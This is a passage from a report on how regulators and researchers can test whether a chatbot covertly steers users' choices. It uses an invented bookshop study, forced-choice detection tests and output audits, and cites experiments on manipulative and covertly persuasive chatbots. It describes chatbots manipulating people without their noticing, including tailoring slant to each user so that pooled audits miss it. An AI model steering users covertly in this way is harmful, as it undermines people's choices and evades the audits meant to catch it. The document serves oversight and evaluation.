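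The unsteered group should be about as large as the covertly steered one. If 20% of the unsteered group choose the target book, a study with 857 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 6 points. It would have the same chance of satisfying the first rule only if the increase were about 11 points, because the whole interval must lie above 5. The openly steered group can be much smaller, because its scores should be far above chance.

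### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the rules work:

| Result | Unsteered (900 people) | Covertly steered (900 people) | Openly steered (200 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the target book | 180 (20%) | 342 (38%) | 66 (33%) |
| Mentioned flat descriptions without prompting | 9 (1%) | 14 (1.6%) | 88 (44%) |
| Said yes when asked about them | 90 (10%) | 108 (12%) | 150 (75%) |
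| Said yes and felt sure | 17 (1.9%) | 20 (2.2%) | 112 (56%) |
| Picked the steered text from the pair | Not tested | 460 (51.1%) | 172 (86%) |

The results satisfy all three rules. Covert steering raised choices of the target book by 18 points, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 22, so it influenced people. Forced-choice accuracy in that group was 51.1%, with an upper limit of 53.9%, which is below 55%. In the openly steered group, accuracy was 86%, with a lower limit of 82%, so the test works for obvious steering.

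The other answers are consistent with this. People reported flat descriptions only 2 points more often after covert steering than after an unsteered chat, a difference that could easily be chance (d' is 0.11). Confident reports were about equally rare in both groups. If a minority of shoppers had plainly seen the slant, the steered group should have had more of them.

If shoppers either recognise the slant or guess, an accuracy of at most 53.9% means that no more than about 8 in 100 recognised it. The steering moved at least 14 in 100, the low end of the interval, so at least 6 in 100 were moved by a slant they couldn't recognise with both texts in front of them. Alternatively, nobody recognised the slant clearly, but everyone had a very faint impression of it, equivalent to a d' of at most 0.14.

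The regulator would conclude that flat descriptions of rival books changed these shoppers' choices, and that the shoppers could barely detect the flat descriptions, if at all. It couldn't conclude that the shoppers were unaware of the publisher's intent or of the effect on their choices, because the test didn't cover either.

If only 110 of the 200 people in the openly steered group (55%) had picked the crude text, the test would have missed even blatant steering, so its conclusion about detection would not hold.

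### What each combination of results would mean

The three rules can produce eight clear combinations. In the table, "no influence" means that the data rule out an increase of 5 points or more in choices of the target book:

| Effect on choices | Forced choice after covert steering | Openly steered group | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Below 55% | Passes | The slant changed choices, and people could barely detect it, if at all |
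| Influence | Below 55% | Fails | The slant changed choices, but whether people noticed is undetermined |
| Influence | Above chance | Passes | The slant changed choices, and at least some people can detect it; whether they did so while choosing depends on their earlier answers |
| Influence | Above chance | Fails | The slant changed choices, and at least some people can detect it, probably more than the score suggests |
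| No influence | Below 55% | Passes | People could barely detect the slant, but it had no sizeable overall effect on choices |
| No influence | Below 55% | Fails | The slant had no sizeable overall effect, and whether people noticed is undetermined |
| No influence | Above chance | Passes | At least some people can detect the slant, and may have resisted it |
| No influence | Above chance | Fails | At least some people can detect the slant, but the test is too poor to show how many |

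Only the first row supports a claim of unnoticed influence. Evaluators will probably misread the third row most often. If 60% of participants pick the steered text, as many as 80% of participants may still be guessing. Influence that many people fail to notice therefore remains possible, but this test hasn't demonstrated it.

A large study can also find that accuracy is above chance but below 55%, for example if 52% of 10,000 people choose correctly. This would mean that people can detect the slant, but only slightly better than chance. Results that meet neither of a rule's conditions, such as an increase in choices somewhere between 2 and 9 points, do not answer that part of the question.

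### What the test costs

Cost is a minor problem. Shen and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or roughly $4 each. At that rate, 2,000 participants would cost about $8,000, plus recruitment fees and the cost of running the model.

Deception is a more serious problem, because researchers can't tell people about covert steering in advance. Shen and colleagues had an ethics board approve their deception, avoided topics involving extreme or illegal harms, and told participants at the start that they wouldn't learn some details until the end. At the end, they revealed the hidden goal and offered to answer questions. Akbulut and colleagues ended with a video, written explanations and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. A quiz doesn't show that people's opinions have recovered, so researchers should also measure those opinions again.

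These precautions limit what researchers can test. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used invented supplements and small bonuses. People may read advice more carefully when their savings are at stake, and might then notice a slant they would miss when choosing a free book. A consent form that mentions withheld details may also make participants more suspicious than ordinary users. Random assignment makes this suspicion equal across groups but doesn't remove it.

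The matched texts are difficult to get right because an instruction to steer can change a reply's length, tone or general quality as well as its slant. People could then pick out the steered text without noticing its slant. When Velez and colleagues gave the same opening messages to a covertly and an openly persuasive chatbot, software trained to predict which replies users prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Someone who picked the worse reply in such a pair would often identify the openly persuasive one. A researcher could check for this problem by asking other people which text is better written, without mentioning steering. If they mostly pick the same text, the forced choice may not be measuring detection of slant.

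Results also go out of date as users learn to recognise tactics they once missed. People who have read about paid promotion in chatbots, for example, may start to look for it. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company decides whether to reassess a released model mainly by asking whether a new version has meaningfully greater capabilities. That criterion suits capability tests, but an awareness test may need repeating even when only the users have changed.

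An evaluator also can't assume that a result from one country holds in another. Akbulut and colleagues compared participants in India with those in Britain and the United States on how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them, and 22 of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference. They didn't test whether awareness varies as much, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be the same everywhere.

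### Simulated users and AI judges

Replacing the shoppers with language models might avoid these costs, but it would give poor evidence about people. A developer can easily instruct a model to play a shopper, let it talk to a steered chatbot and ask whether it noticed anything. However, the model can process the whole transcript again when it answers, while a shopper has to remember the conversation. The developer also decides how suspicious the simulated shopper is. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, gave each simulated user one of four descriptions, which set how much the user knew and how readily they resisted advice.

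Simulated users can even change what the chatbot does. When the chatbot was told to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies to real people contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 64.5% of its replies to simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated users converse. They also say they could prompt the chatbot more aggressively when no human would read its replies, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the users.

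AI judges, models that read a transcript and label any manipulation in it, can be inaccurate on difficult cases. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on a set of difficult ones labelled by two people. Human specialists didn't agree much with the judge on such cases either, though they agreed with it more than they did with ordinary people.

Even a perfect judge of the text would not measure how the conversation affected the user. Shen and colleagues applied several existing detection methods to their 1,035 conversations. Only one of the nine resulting scores correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was weak (0.14). The researchers also asked four language models to predict each person's final belief from the conversation and the starting belief. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to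 0.46, so the transcripts did contain useful information, but the typical error was 20 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. Predicting the average change for everyone would have done about as well as the weaker models, since the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22.

Those predictions were about what people believed, not whether they noticed being influenced. If a model correctly labels a reply as slanted, the text contains enough evidence to detect the slant, but a shopper may not have used that evidence. For example, in the experiment with hidden AI teammates, a statistical model could usually identify the AI, while people could barely tell. A developer could train a model to predict what users will say when asked about steering, but would need a human study to train it and another to check it whenever the chatbot or its users changed.

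Models can still help prepare the study. They can check that the steered conversations contain the intended slant and that the matched texts cover the same books. They can also help find faults in the questions before researchers pay 2,000 people to answer them.

### Auditing what the chatbot says

Regulators can find out whether a chatbot is steering users without asking the users anything. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it there. An auditor can send the same requests to one chatbot over time, or to several chatbots, and compare the replies.

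For the bookshop, an auditor could write 400 requests, each with five equally suitable books from five publishers, and randomly swap the publishers' names between the books. A fair chatbot would give each publisher the warmest description about 20% of the time. If one publisher got it 30% of the time, the excess would be five standard errors, too large to be chance. Because the auditor assigned the names at random, differences in the books' quality couldn't explain it. This audit needs no deception or participants, and the auditor could repeat it every night. To find omissions, the auditor would also need a list of books that the chatbot ought to have mentioned.

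Some tests of a model's outputs are not audits in this sense. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports how often models try to persuade when instructed to. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried on plainly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. These results show what a company could make a model do, but to learn whether a company is doing it, an auditor has to test the product customers use, including the company's hidden instructions.

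Covert steering can be rare enough for a small audit to miss. The chatbot in the basic-income experiment raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations with the covertly steered group. An auditor reading randomly chosen conversations would need about 87 of them for a 95% chance of seeing even one mention, and many more to show that the mentions were unusually frequent. The auditor could test more efficiently by sending requests on subjects where steering is likely. Similarly, Velez and colleagues replayed people's earlier conversations under the persuasive instructions to predict how often the chatbot would bring up basic income. An auditor could replay a fixed set of conversations whenever a company updates its chatbot.

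The steering may also depend on the user. The basic-income chatbot argued against each person's existing view, defending the policy to opponents and criticizing it to supporters. An auditor who pooled its replies to all users might find arguments on both sides and conclude that it was balanced. To catch this, the auditor would have to send the same requests from accounts with different stated opinions and compare the replies.
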